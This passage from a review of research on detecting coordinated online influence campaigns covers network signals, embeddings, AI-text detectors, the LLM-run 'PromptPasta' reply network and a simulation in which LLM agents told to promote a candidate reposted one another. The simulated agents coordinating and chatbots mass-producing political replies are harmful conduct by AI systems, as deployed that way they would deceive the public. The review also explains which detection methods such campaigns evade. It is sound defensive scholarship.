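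Some of the resulting clusters were clearly promoting coins. Prices of three of the coins spiked after bursts of synchronized tweets in December 2017, but cryptocurrency prices in general were soaring that month, so the tweets may have had little to do with the spikes. Other clusters were spam or advertising unrelated to cryptocurrencies, so accounts linked by timing were acting together, but not necessarily in the scheme the researchers were looking for.

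The choice of time window matters a lot. Mannocci and colleagues list studies with windows from one second to eleven days. Short windows suit tightly synchronized accounts, while looser human activity needs longer ones, which also produce more coincidental matches. If one window runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and the next from 10:30 to 11:00, posts at 10:29 and 10:31 won't count as a match. Overlapping windows catch such pairs but require more computing.

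Accounts can also be linked by their handles, the names that start with @. Twitter users can change their handles, and another account can then take the old one. This sharing is much harder to explain innocently than a shared hashtag. Pacheco and colleagues found 7,879 accounts that had shared handles. In one case, 23 accounts took the same handle within five days, perhaps to keep a banned persona active. In another, six accounts rotated through names that included both @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and had apparently been raising money from both Trump's supporters and his opponents.

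Many of the coordinated accounts in these studies looked human. Pacheco and colleagues had bot scores, which estimate how automated an account looks, for the accounts that matched on handles, images and hashtag sequences. Coordinated accounts were more likely than others to score high, but in two of those three studies most of them scored low. Bot detectors make mistakes, so some of the low-scoring accounts may have been well-disguised bots. Even so, removing every account with a low score would have excluded most of the coordinated accounts in those two studies.

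### Choosing a threshold

A cutoff other than the top 0.5% of connections would give a different list of suspected accounts. Mannocci and colleagues say that researchers typically pick such thresholds arbitrarily.

In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) measured how much strict thresholds worsen detection. They used 49 million tweets from campaigns that Twitter had attributed to six countries or pairs of countries, along with tweets by ordinary users who discussed similar topics. Twitter's attributions allowed them to compare the strict settings in earlier studies with the settings that worked best.

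Each method's score is its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen campaign account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| What the accounts had in common | Average AUC, earlier settings | Average AUC, best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Links to websites | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Hashtag sequences | 0.59 | 0.68 |
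| Retweeted posts | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Very fast retweets | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Similar text | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The earlier settings could still be useful, even though they did little better than chance. When a method only sorts accounts into "flagged" and "not flagged", its AUC is the average of its recall and the share of ordinary accounts it doesn't flag. An AUC of 0.55 could therefore come from a filter that catches 10% of a campaign and flags no ordinary accounts, and an AUC of 0.69 from one that catches 50% of the campaign and flags 12% of ordinary accounts.

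The second filter has the better score. But if 1% of the accounts belong to the campaign, only about 4% of the accounts it flags will. The first filter would be better for automatic suspensions, but it would reveal very little about the campaign's size. The best settings came from labeled data, so an investigator facing a new campaign couldn't have known them.

Luceri and colleagues got better results by using an account's position in the whole network instead of the strength of single connections. They measured position with eigenvector centrality, which is high for accounts with many connections to other well-connected accounts. The idea is that two fans may happen to be very similar, but a member of a campaign tends to be similar to a large group whose members also resemble one another. They then combined all five networks in the table, connecting two accounts if any of the five did. Ranking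 accounts by centrality in this combined network raised the AUC to 0.84.

A classifier trained on labeled accounts did even better, with an AUC of 0.95. But the comparison may have been too easy, because the researchers had the full history of each campaign account and only up to 100 tweets for each ordinary user. In the Chinese data, that is about 2,700 tweets per campaign account and 46 per ordinary user. An account with 2,700 tweets has many more chances to match another account, so the methods may partly have been detecting how much data each account had.

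### Testing whether a similarity is surprising

Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) show in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* that very active accounts end up looking alike, even if they are unrelated, because they use so many popular hashtags. It is therefore a mistake to apply a fixed similarity threshold to every account, since a similarity of 0.74 is less suspicious between very active accounts than between less active ones.

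Their solution is to compare each pair of accounts with a randomized version of the same data. Imagine writing every use of a hashtag on a card, shuffling the cards and dealing each account as many as it had before. The accounts stay just as active and the hashtags stay just as popular, but any coordination is gone. (The researchers used a faster approximation of this.) They simulated 100,000 similarities for each combination of activity levels and calculated:

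p-value = (1 + number of simulated similarities at least as high as the real one) ÷ (1 + 100,000)

A low p-value means that activity and popularity alone would rarely make two accounts so similar. In data from a Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the more active pair, so the more active accounts were less alike than most random pairs with the same activity. The typical random similarity was about 0.2 for two accounts with ten hashtag uses each, but above 0.9 for two accounts with 500 uses each.

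A low p-value for one pair of accounts isn't enough to show coordination. If an investigator tests 800,000 pairs that all behave randomly, about 8,000 will have a p-value below 0.01. Silva and colleagues therefore combined evidence across retweets, hashtags and web links, and then across all of an account's partners, by multiplying the p-values. If a pair has p-values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three signals, the product is 0.002. Multiplying probabilities this way is valid only if the signals are independent, and they aren't, since people who retweet a newspaper probably also link to it. Silva and colleagues use the product to rank accounts, not as a p-value.

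They tested the method on nine campaigns, with about 152,000 accounts in total. The best version had an average AUC of about 0.75, but the average hides enormous differences:

| Campaign | AUC of the best version overall |
|---|---|
| Venezuela | 1.00 |
| Cuba | 0.97 |
| Ecuador | 0.93 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.88 |
| Iran, third dataset | 0.76 |
| China | 0.67 |
| Iran, fourth dataset | 0.63 |
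| Iran, first dataset | 0.60 |
| Iran, sixth dataset | 0.34 |

In the last case, the method usually ranked ordinary users as more suspicious than the campaign's accounts. Investigators can't tell beforehand whether a new campaign will resemble the Venezuelan one or the sixth Iranian one, so failing to find coordinated accounts with this method is weak evidence that there are none.

The scores also leave out every account that was too inactive to assess. Only about 4,900 of the roughly 9,800 campaign accounts passed the activity filters, so even a perfect ranking would have missed half of them. About 5,000 ordinary accounts also passed, so campaign accounts made up roughly half of the test sample. Precision would be much lower in real use, where campaign accounts are rarer.

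Shuffling the data removes the effects of activity and popularity, but not of shared interests. Two strangers who both follow Venezuelan baseball will use the same unusual hashtags, and their overlap will be greater than in the shuffled data. One remedy is to compare suspected accounts with those of real people who discuss the same subjects.

In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) compared campaign accounts with ordinary users discussing the same topics to check an earlier claim that thirteen states were strategically coordinating their information operations with one another. Some states did look connected. For example, accounts from the campaign that Twitter linked to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates interacted noticeably with accounts from Qatar's. But ordinary users who discuss Gulf politics also interact across borders, and the comparison for that pair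 gave p-values of 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies. None of their 197 tests on different pairs and signals showed significant evidence of coordination between states.

This means the earlier evidence couldn't support the claim that governments cooperated. Thick lines between Russia, China and Iran in a network diagram are not convincing evidence of cooperation if the lines between other users are similarly thick. Some governments may still have cooperated, especially as suitable comparison users weren't available for every campaign.

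### Combining several signals

A campaign that spreads its message through hashtags may hardly use retweets, and an investigator won't know at the start which actions a campaign relies on. In *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025) build a network with a separate layer for each kind of action, such as retweets, hashtags, mentions and web links, and then look for groups of accounts with strong connections across the layers.

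Their method also avoids a fixed time window. Each time two accounts use the same item, the strength of their connection grows by:

e^(−β × time between the posts) ÷ (number of accounts that used the item − 1)

β controls how quickly a match loses value as the gap between posts grows, and each layer has its own β. Suppose β halves the value every ten minutes. If two accounts post the same web link ten minutes apart, and 11 accounts posted it in total, the match adds 0.5 ÷ 10, or 0.05. If 1,001 accounts posted it, the match adds only 0.0005. Repeated matches on obscure links therefore add much more to the total than a single match on a viral link.

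Iannucci and colleagues compared 20 versions of detection methods, including their own, on 26 labeled campaigns. They ranked the methods on each campaign by a type of precision that rewards finding large groups, so 1 would be the best possible average rank and 20 the worst:

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Several layers with time decay | 3.12 |
| Mentioning the same users at about the same time | 3.38 |
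| Using the same hashtags at about the same time | 5.58 |
| Identical hashtag sequences | 13.35 |
| Retweeting the same posts | 15.35 |

The researchers' method came first on this measure of precision, which isn't too surprising because they designed the measure. Across all six measures they used, their method came second, behind the much simpler one based on mentions. Its best cluster also tended to have high precision but low recall, so an analyst could trust the group but would have to keep looking for the rest of the campaign.

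An identical hashtag sequence is strong evidence of coordination when it occurs, but many campaigns don't produce any, so the method finds nothing in them. Its poor rank is therefore consistent with the 2018 midterm study. The benchmark covers only campaigns that Twitter caught.

An investigator combining signals can flag accounts that match on any signal, which raises recall, or only those that match on several, which raises precision. Requiring several matches can leave no accounts flagged. *Israel Hamas War on X* merged networks for five signals and found no pair of accounts that matched on more than one of them.

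Several studies have found this lack of overlap and explained it as a deliberate strategy, in which a campaign gives different groups of accounts different jobs. That may well be right, but low overlap alone doesn't show it, because strict thresholds could produce much the same result. If every account in a campaign did everything, and two methods each caught a random 10% of them, only 1% of the accounts would appear in both lists, or about one in nineteen of all the accounts caught.

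### X, Facebook and Telegram in 2024

Most research covers one platform at a time, usually Twitter. Hashtags and retweets don't carry over well to other platforms, but a web address is the same everywhere. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (Cinus, Minici and Luceri, 2024) used shared web links to connect accounts across X, Facebook and Telegram before the 2024 US election, based on public posts from May and June that contained election keywords.

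The researchers considered only accounts that had shared at least ten different links, and ignored extremely common or extremely rare links. To choose thresholds without labeled data, they tried many combinations and watched how densely connected the remaining groups became. A sudden rise in density suggested that they had removed the coincidental matches and reached a tightly connected core. They separately searched for accounts on the same platform that posted very similar text.

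| Platform | Accounts, pages or channels studied | Flagged as coordinated | Share flagged | Flagged by both links and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 178,379 | 764 | 0.43% | 0.5% |
| Telegram | 15,537 | 233 | 1.49% | 1.3% |
| Facebook | 6,137 | 25 | 0.41% | 0% |

The last column is the overlap between the two sets of flagged accounts, and it is again tiny.

The network connected many Telegram channels with accounts on X, while Facebook remained mostly separate. The coordinated accounts often shared the same far-right and conspiracy websites. Those on Telegram, about 1% of the channels in the data, posted more than 2,000 messages with links to Russian state-affiliated media, nearly half of all such links. Cinus and colleagues treat this as possible evidence of foreign interference. It is good evidence that a small group did much of the sharing, but an American who likes Russian television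 could share the same videos without working for anyone in Russia.

All 16 accounts flagged on Facebook for similar text were associated with The Young Turks, a left-leaning American news network. Their posts may be no more deceptive than similar posts from a newspaper's sports and politics accounts.

### Coordinated accounts on TikTok

These methods are harder to use on TikTok, where people rarely repost videos or share web links, and constantly borrow each other's sounds and formats for fun. Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, studied 1.35 million videos about the US election, posted by about 362,000 users between August and October 2024. They tested seven signals, some from research on Twitter and some specific to TikTok.

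Linking accounts by identical hashtag sequences worked well, revealing a cluster of 68 accounts in August, a completely different cluster of 68 in September and one of 19 in October. All the August accounts had usernames starting with the name of the same presidential candidate, whom the study doesn't identify. One sequence of five hashtags appeared in 624 of their video descriptions. The accounts posted within minutes of one another, and their videos all had the same "Team" watermark with the candidate's name.

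The shared watermark and the candidate's name in the usernames are probably not a coincidence, but an openly organized group of supporters might also use them. The September cluster looks more deceptive, because 21 of its 68 accounts had usernames made of the word "user" and a long number, and many of those had empty profiles with suspiciously high follower counts. The accounts posted political debate clips next to unrelated footage, such as a person making chocolate.

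Other signals revealed groups that a hashtag search would have missed. In August, 16 accounts promoted a website offering a free film about another candidate, and none of their posts had hashtags. By September the group had 33 accounts. A search for synchronized posting found more accounts promoting the same candidate, as well as groups with no obvious political goal. One sold merchandise for both parties, and another copied videos about the stock market. In September, a group asking for donations for families in Gaza used election keywords to get more attention.

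Researchers also compared the videos' speech and pictures. Two accounts matched on speech only if they posted identical spoken passages in the same second at least twice. Even under this strict rule, 102 accounts matched in August and 42 in September. The September accounts used the same audio with different pictures, so comparing the images alone could have missed them.

Three TikTok features were much less useful. In a "duet", a user puts their own video next to somebody else's, and in a "stitch" they play a clip from it first. Users can also reply to a comment with a video. None of these produced a cluster that looked like a campaign. People mostly used them to argue with or react to popular videos, so many strangers responded to the same video. A researcher who treated every shared action as suspicious would have flagged many ordinary arguments.

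Luceri and colleagues chose to favor precision over recall, and two people checked the clusters independently. Their results are therefore a lower bound on this kind of activity in the videos they collected. The results can't be used to estimate what share of all election videos on TikTok came from coordinated accounts.

Most of these methods depend on accounts repeating something exactly or acting at the same time. *TeleTwin (2026)*, a paper about detecting AI-powered campaigns on Telegram, argues that language models make it easy to avoid this kind of surface overlap. The TikTok evidence only partly supports this. More than a third of the August cluster's videos had AI-generated voices, of nine different types, so the accounts didn't all sound alike, but they still used the same five hashtags in the same order.

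## Finding posts that say the same thing in different words

A campaign's accounts can push one message without repeating a link, a sentence or a string of hashtags. To find these accounts, an investigator has to compare what the posts mean. Most researchers do this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts.

### How embeddings link accounts

A language model learns to produce embeddings from a large amount of text. Developers can then train it on pairs of sentences with the same meaning, adjusting it until both sentences in a pair get similar numbers. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, and no single number means anything obvious, but three are enough to show the arithmetic:

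| Post | Invented embedding |
|---|---|
| "Swimmers lose their lake until October while crews fix the dam." | (0.9, 0.3, 0.1) |
| "Six months without the reservoir? The dam repairs had better be worth it." | (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) |
| "Bus fares go up again on Monday." | (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) |

Cosine similarity, which researchers use to compare the articles that accounts share, works on these numbers too. The two reservoir posts have a similarity of 0.97, although they share almost no words. The bus post scores 0.27 with the first and 0.40 with the second. Some models also give similar numbers to a sentence and its translation, so an investigator can match posts across languages.

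Embeddings capture the subject of a post better than the opinion it expresses. "Closing the reservoir was the right decision" and "Closing the reservoir was the wrong decision" will usually have very similar embeddings, so an investigator who links accounts by this similarity can link accounts that hold opposing views.

One pair of similar posts says little about two accounts, so the next step is to count the similar pairs. Busy accounts will have more of them by luck, and one way to correct for this is:

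Link strength = similar pairs of posts ÷ √(first account's posts × second account's posts)

Suppose two news channels each publish 400 posts in a week, and 40 pairs are similar because both channels cover the same events. Their link strength is 40 ÷ 400, or 0.1. If two small channels each publish 20 posts, with 10 similar pairs, their link strength is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. The small channels therefore look more suspicious by this measure, even though they have fewer similar pairs. *TeleTwin* used this formula on Telegram channels after raw counts ranked large ordinary channels above the campaigns it was meant to find.

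### Matching posts on Parler

Ng and colleagues used embeddings to look for coordinated messages around the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Their dataset contained 1.7 million Parler posts by about 290,000 users, and 98% of the posts dated from January 3 to 10.

Hashtags would have been little use for linking accounts, because users averaged about six posts each and only 0.20 posts with a hashtag. Ng and colleagues also say that users rarely echoed each other's posts, which would rule out linking accounts by shared reposts. Their figures only partly support this. Users averaged 6.33 echoes each, although the averages were between 2 and 3 in the groups of accounts the study focused on.

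They assigned accounts to those groups by searching usernames and display names for certain words. Accounts with "marine" or "veteran" in either name went into the military group, those with "patriot" went into the patriot group, and those with terms such as "qanon" went into the group for QAnon, a conspiracy theory in which Trump is the enemy of a secret ring of child abusers.

| Group | Accounts | Posts | Posts per account | Posts with a hashtag per account |
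|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | about 290,000 | about 1.7 million | 5.9 | 0.20 |
| Military | 975 | 14,745 | 15.1 | 0.24 |
| Patriot | 5,472 | 81,293 | 14.9 | 0.34 |
| QAnon | 3,400 | 71,998 | 21.2 | 0.34 |

The method then had five steps:

1. Remove the echoes, so that a match means two people each published similar text of their own.
2. Convert each post into 768 numbers with BERT, a Google language model from 2018.
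3. Link each post to its nearest neighbors, the posts with the highest cosine similarity to it. The number of neighbors is the base-2 logarithm of the number of posts, which would be about 17 for the 168,000 posts by the three groups.
4. Link the accounts by adding up the similarities between their linked posts. If two accounts have two pairs of linked posts, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, the link between the accounts has a weight of 1.7.
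5. Keep only the links whose weight is more than one standard deviation above the average. With an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the cutoff would be 3.5.

In matrix form, the fourth step is:

U = P × A × Pᵀ

P records who wrote each post, A contains the similarities between neighboring posts, and U contains the resulting links between accounts.

Ng and colleagues describe seven clusters in what remained. Three consisted mainly of patriot accounts. In the first, accounts disputed the electoral vote count, in the second they promised that the truth about the election would come out, and in the third they vowed to fight for the republic and the president. In a fourth cluster, QAnon accounts predicted that Trump would win, posted updates about the situation at the Capitol and blamed left-wing infiltrators for the violence. In a fifth, military accounts repeated "Stop the Steal",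 the slogan of the movement to overturn the election. Accounts in a sixth, at the edge of the network, called for justice and revolution. Those in the seventh called in French for freedom, and many of their usernames ended in the names of Canadian provinces.

### What the Parler clusters can show

Ng and colleagues conclude that they found coordinated groups, and note that each cluster's messages were consistent. But the method groups accounts by message similarity, so the clusters would have been consistent whether or not anyone had organized them.

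People also had an obvious reason to write similar things. Nearly all the posts came from eight days in which Trump's supporters were waiting for Congress to certify an election they believed he had won, and then reacting to the same riot. Thousands of them could have written that the election was stolen without any contact with each other, because they had heard it from Trump.

The cutoff doesn't solve this problem, because it depends on the average in the same data. Even if nobody had coordinated, some links would have been heavier than others, and the heaviest would have passed. The third step has a similar weakness, since every post gets its nearest neighbors even if none is very close.

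The formula also does not correct for how much people posted, and every match adds to the total. The patriot and military accounts posted about two and a half times as often as the average user, and the QAnon accounts more than three times as often, so some of the strongest links may connect people who simply posted a lot about the election.

Choosing the groups by name is also a problem. People who call themselves patriots or put a QAnon slogan in their name openly share an outlook, so you would expect them to post similar things. The words were also imprecise. "Patriot" matches fans of the New England Patriots, and "marine" matches a French first name. One of the QAnon terms was the single letter Q, which would match any name containing that letter, such as Jacqueline, unless the search required it to stand alone.

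The study also says that these groups used more hashtags than average. This is true per account, but they used fewer per post because they posted so much more. The study's table gives about 4,300 views per post for all users, 6,700 for the QAnon accounts, 3,900 for the military group and 3,000 for the patriots. Only the QAnon accounts were above average, although the study concludes that all three groups' posts were shown to more people than average.

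Some of the users probably did plan their posts together, and the method is a reasonable way to reduce a very large amount of text to a list of accounts worth reading. But showing coordination would require a comparison with other Trump supporters writing about the same events, or evidence other than the users' opinions, such as when they posted. Ng and colleagues did not use posting times but suggest them for future work.

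### PromptPasta

"Copypasta" is internet slang for a block of text that people repeatedly copy and paste. Alethea, a company that sells software for detecting online manipulation, coined "PromptPasta" for the AI version, in which a language model produces many slightly different posts from one instruction. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes at least 400 X accounts that mostly praised members of the second Trump administration.

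The accounts posted only replies to others, usually media outlets and influencers. Over 90 days they averaged about 390 replies a day in total, roughly one per account. Replies about Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, varied in wording but kept calling her "honest" and "transparent".

The best evidence that a language model was involved is an error message that one account posted, an apology saying that it was "simply here to assist you with your request". Alethea tried several chatbots, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes produced exactly the same message, which is good evidence that this account published a chatbot's output. Alethea also asked Gemini where the message came from. Its answer, that the message sounded like a Google model, adds almost nothing because chatbots can't reliably recognize their own text.

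The evidence of AI is more indirect for the other accounts. Some misspelled Leavitt's first name or used the hashtag #Trump2021, years out of date. One post ended in "#MAGA" with part of an image link attached, although the network posted no images. These mistakes suggest that nobody was checking the posts, but they could occur without a language model. The stray image link could also come from copying somebody else's post.

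*Propaganda Forensics (2026)* applies the same kind of reasoning to another AI-driven campaign, using leaked instructions and repeated text to work out how its operators produced the material. Such leaks are valuable, but investigators can't count on them.

The evidence that the PromptPasta accounts belonged together is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the wording of their posts. Most of the accounts were created in batches on the same dates, and no event explained a rush of new users on those dates. Many had stolen profile pictures, and some used the same one. They posted mainly between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Eastern time and almost never on weekends. Plenty of people post from work, but 400 unrelated political enthusiasts would not all post so rarely on weekends.

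After the Justice Department said in July 2025 that it would not release a "client list" of the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, some accounts in a cluster of about 140 defended the decision and others accused Trump of lying. Some accounts also praised the liberal television host Rachel Maddow while others attacked her, and at least one did both. Alethea attributes these contradictions to the language model matching the mood of surrounding posts instead of following a fixed script. That seems likely for accounts that only wrote replies, but an operator testing different messages could have produced the same contradictions.

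Alethea did not identify who ran the network and found no link to a foreign government. It says the varied wording made the network harder for its software to detect, and that its matches came mainly from account details and posting behavior. The company has a commercial interest in calling the problem difficult, but the account details are specific enough for others to check. X suspended at least 70 of the accounts during the investigation.

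### Why one short post is hard to classify

Yang and Menczer found in 2023 that software for detecting machine-written text was unreliable on the botnet they studied. Short posts are particularly hard for such software because it looks for statistical habits, such as a preference for certain words or sentence patterns, and a 30-word reply contains very few of them. A person and a chatbot could both write "Great briefing today, so refreshing to have an honest press secretary".

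Machine-written tweets were hard to identify even before ChatGPT. The 2021 dataset *TweepFake* contained 25,572 tweets, half by 23 bots and half by the 17 people those bots imitated. After testing 13 detectors, its researchers concluded that even expert human readers had difficulty identifying short texts from GPT-2, which now looks primitive.

Ordinary readers also struggle to recognize machine-written posts. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 people to pick out the bots in discussion threads, and they did poorly. Some participants still felt uneasy about AI-written posts, so readers may sense something that they miss when asked to judge. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment by Spitale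 and colleagues in which 697 people couldn't distinguish GPT-3's tweets from those of real users.

*AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* reports clear differences between people's replies and those of nine language models. On Reddit, eight of the models differed significantly from people on all or nearly all of the ten categories of topic and emotion on which the models performed worst.

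Both findings can be true, because the second compares large collections of text. A detector that is fairly useless on one post may be informative about a thousand. Similarly, a few hundred measurements would show that Dutch people are taller than Italians on average, but you can't work out somebody's nationality from their height.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not be enough to identify a coordinated campaign, because genuine accounts also post such text. Many people use a chatbot to translate a post or fix its grammar, and a newsroom may use one to promote its articles.

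### Adding up unreliable scores

Suppose a detector flags 70% of AI-written posts but also 10% of human ones, and an investigator runs it on accounts with 20 posts each. An account that always uses AI will have about 14 flagged posts, and a human account about two. Selecting accounts with at least eight flagged posts catches 99.9% of the AI accounts and about 0.04% of the human ones.

That is a large improvement, but it depends on the detector's mistakes on one person's posts being independent of each other, which they probably aren't. The detector may flag nearly every post by someone who writes stiff, formal English, and checking more of their posts will then make the wrong result look more certain.

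The same detector can reveal a burst of AI posts on one topic. If people write 1,000 posts about a reservoir in an hour, it will wrongly flag about 100 of them, give or take 10 or so. If a campaign adds 200 AI posts, the number of flagged posts rises to about 240. That increase is clearly larger than normal variation, but the investigator still can't tell which posts are AI-written, since about 100 of the 240 are false alarms. If the campaign adds only 10 posts, the total rises to about 107, which is within normal variation.

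In *Lost in Transformation*, Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with several classifiers, including a "siamese" neural network, which processes two texts in the same way and compares the results. They found that unreliable classifiers could still reveal a campaign, as long as it released a lot of artificial content at once.

A more developed version, *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026), appeared in the journal *PLOS One* on November 25, 2026. Grimme used GPT to write artificial messages and planted them in real streams of posts, so he knew which ones were artificial. He compared several detectors on single messages, and the best was based on RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. He then combined the detector's scores by user, by period and by topic. Each grouping can expose a different pattern, since a campaign might use a few accounts heavily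 or spread its posts over many accounts that all take up the same new topic.

In the artificial scenarios, the combined scores recovered clear patterns of small campaigns, which Grimme calls "micro-campaigns". He then applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content, along with signs of coordination across users, periods and emerging topics.

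The test with planted messages is the stronger result because its correct answers were known. Nobody has a complete list of the machine-written election posts, so the second result depends heavily on the detector's false positives. A constant false positive rate wouldn't create a rising trend by itself, but a change in what people were writing about could. Even if AI use was rising, some of the increase would have come from ordinary people who had started using chatbots.

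### Asking a language model to find the campaign

Language models can also detect influence campaigns. Luceri, Boniardi and Ferrara (2023) tried this in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Influence Campaigns in Social Media* with Llama 2, an early model from Meta that people can run on their own computers. They used data from Twitter campaigns linked to Russia, Ecuador and Venezuela, and from one linked jointly to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates.

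One study asked a language model whether single tweets belonged to an influence campaign, with or without a definition and examples, and also trained it on labeled tweets. One of the example campaign tweets accused Qatar of funding terrorism, but a private citizen could have written the same thing. Without other information, the model can learn to recognize a campaign's topics but can't determine whether anybody organized it.

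They therefore also trained models to judge whole accounts. Llama 2 accepts only text, so they described each account's retweets, network position and profile details in words. On later data, the language models did about as well as earlier methods, and often better. Giving a model all this information at once made its results worse, perhaps because a small model from 2023 couldn't handle such long inputs well.

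The researchers trained on the earlier part of each campaign and tested on accounts from the later part. This is fairer than mixing the two, but training on the first half of Venezuela's campaign still makes the second half easier to detect than a new campaign would be. Campaign accounts made up about 17% to 20% of the test accounts in three of the four datasets, so precision would be lower in most real searches, where they are rarer.

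A simpler use of a language model is to sort posts by the claim they make. *State-sponsored agenda setting* used GPT-4o mini to classify a random sample of 40,000 posts about President Zelenskyy of Ukraine by whether they supported the idea that he was corrupt, debunked it or were about something else. This separates posts that support a claim from posts that debunk it, which embedding similarity often fails to do.

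Two people checked 299 of the posts. Of the posts the model labelled as supporting the corruption claim, 87% did support it, but the model found only 58% of all the posts that did. For every 100 posts supporting the claim, it would label about 67, 58 of them correctly, so a campaign would look about a third smaller than it was. Most of the disagreements involved posts that needed an image, an earlier message or knowledge of the day's news to understand. A newer model might interpret the text better, but it would still need the image to classify posts that depend on one.

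### Simulated agents that knew their teammates

If AI agents run the accounts, there may be no written plan for an investigator to uncover. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested whether such agents would coordinate without one in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. They built a simulated social network with 50 AI agents. Ten were campaign operators, told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

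The researchers ran the simulation three times in each of three settings. In the first, the operators knew their goal but not who their teammates were. In the second, they also had a list of their teammates. In the third, they met every five rounds to review their results and propose strategies, and a separate agent turned the most common suggestions into a shared plan.

| | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared planning | Ordinary agents |
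|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reposts that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity of reposts between pairs of agents | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of original posts between pairs of agents | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |

The operator agents reposted each other almost exclusively just from knowing who their teammates were, though nobody had told them to. One agent explained that it wanted to repost a message to support a teammate and "show solidarity". Planning meetings added little to this effect. In those meetings, the agents settled on familiar tactics, such as boosting successful posts and using the same phrases.

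But a shared goal and a shared hashtag produced most of this pattern, even when the operators didn't know who their teammates were. Without that knowledge, they still chose a teammate 82% of the time when reposting. Choosing at random would have given about 18%, since 9 of the other 49 agents were operators. Their posts were also already very similar, and learning their teammates' names raised that similarity by only 0.01.

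The comparison with ordinary agents is less impressive because the operators were all promoting one candidate, while the ordinary agents had varied interests and included opponents. A fairer comparison would be with 10 agents playing sincere fans of the candidate, whose posts might be nearly as similar to each other as the operators' posts were. The simulation was also small, and real users are less alike than 40 characters played by a language model.

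The result is mildly encouraging for detection because these agents left the same traces that investigators look for in human campaigns, including dense clusters, similar posts and shared reposts. However, the agents were told to spread a hashtag and had no reason to hide, while some real campaigns may try to avoid detection.

### What rewording hides and what it leaves

*TeleTwin* tests more directly how well detection works when a language model writes the posts. The researchers took real messages from 195 Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025 and added invented channels to the data, without posting anything on Telegram. The invented channels mixed ordinary news comments with posts promoting a fictional story. Because the researchers had created the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels took part.

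Methods that look for identical text, shared links or synchronized posting each worked very well on campaigns with the trait they look for, but no better than chance on campaigns without it. Comparing the words in the posts still worked fairly well when the posts had been reworded, especially if the story contained an unusual name, but did worse when the story was a vague rumor.

Embeddings did much better. They separated the campaign from the ordinary channels perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, whenever the campaign repeated its story often. This held even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

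They struggled when the campaign was quieter and its story was vague. The AUC was still between 0.87 and 0.94, but at most one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. Even with an AUC of 0.94, about 6% of the 195 ordinary channels (about 12) can rank above a typical campaign channel, which is enough to fill the top ten.

Lowering the threshold finds more of a quiet campaign but also flags more ordinary channels. In the hardest case, catching 80% of the campaign's channels meant wrongly flagging about 17% of the ordinary ones. These mistakes affected roughly 30% of the channels devoted to alternative views of geopolitics and 29% of those that compile publicly available intelligence, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Some groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. It is fairly clear why the mistakes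 happen, though. Channels that relay the same news agencies resemble a campaign, as do state-aligned outlets that echo one another.

Evidence about the accounts themselves doesn't depend on wording. Rewriting a post doesn't change the account's creation date, which is why the PromptPasta network remained visible. *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs* (Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023) describes software that identifies state-sponsored accounts without using the text at all, from the order in which they post and share and the reactions they get. Operators can try to imitate ordinary behavior too, so this evidence may not last, but using a language model to write the posts doesn't remove it.

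Embeddings may become less useful as more ordinary people write with AI. *TeleTwin* also tested detection in a simulated version of Telegram where language models ran all the channels, and every method failed. The typical ordinary channel was about 40 times as similar to its closest matches as in the real data, so the campaign no longer stood out. The simulation exaggerates the problem because its channels all used the same model and reacted to the same headlines, while real users have different models and different things to say.

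The embedding method also wrongly flagged some ordinary channels because they had seen the simulated campaigns' fictional story and repeated it in their own words. In each of two runs, it wrongly flagged about 65 ordinary channels, 11 of which had picked up the story.

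## Telling deceptive coordination from genuine movements

Matching links, hashtags and messages can show that accounts behave alike, but not whether anyone was deceived. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2022) noted that researchers had done well at detecting coordination but had only limited success in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic.

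Suppose fifty accounts complain about the reservoir closure in very similar terms. They might belong to fifty neighbors, the members of an angling club, the staff of a rival water company or one man with fifty logins. An investigator can narrow this down by answering five questions in order, using different evidence for each:

| Question | What outsiders can see | What only the platform holds |
|---|---|---|
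| Is the similarity beyond chance? | Public posts and their times | Complete records, including deleted posts |
| Is there an innocent common cause? | Share buttons, news events, open calls to post | Records of which app sent each post |
| Are the identities false? | Account histories, copied photos | Sign-up details and logins |
| Who controls the accounts? | Language traces, reused images, posting hours | Devices, internet addresses, ad payments |
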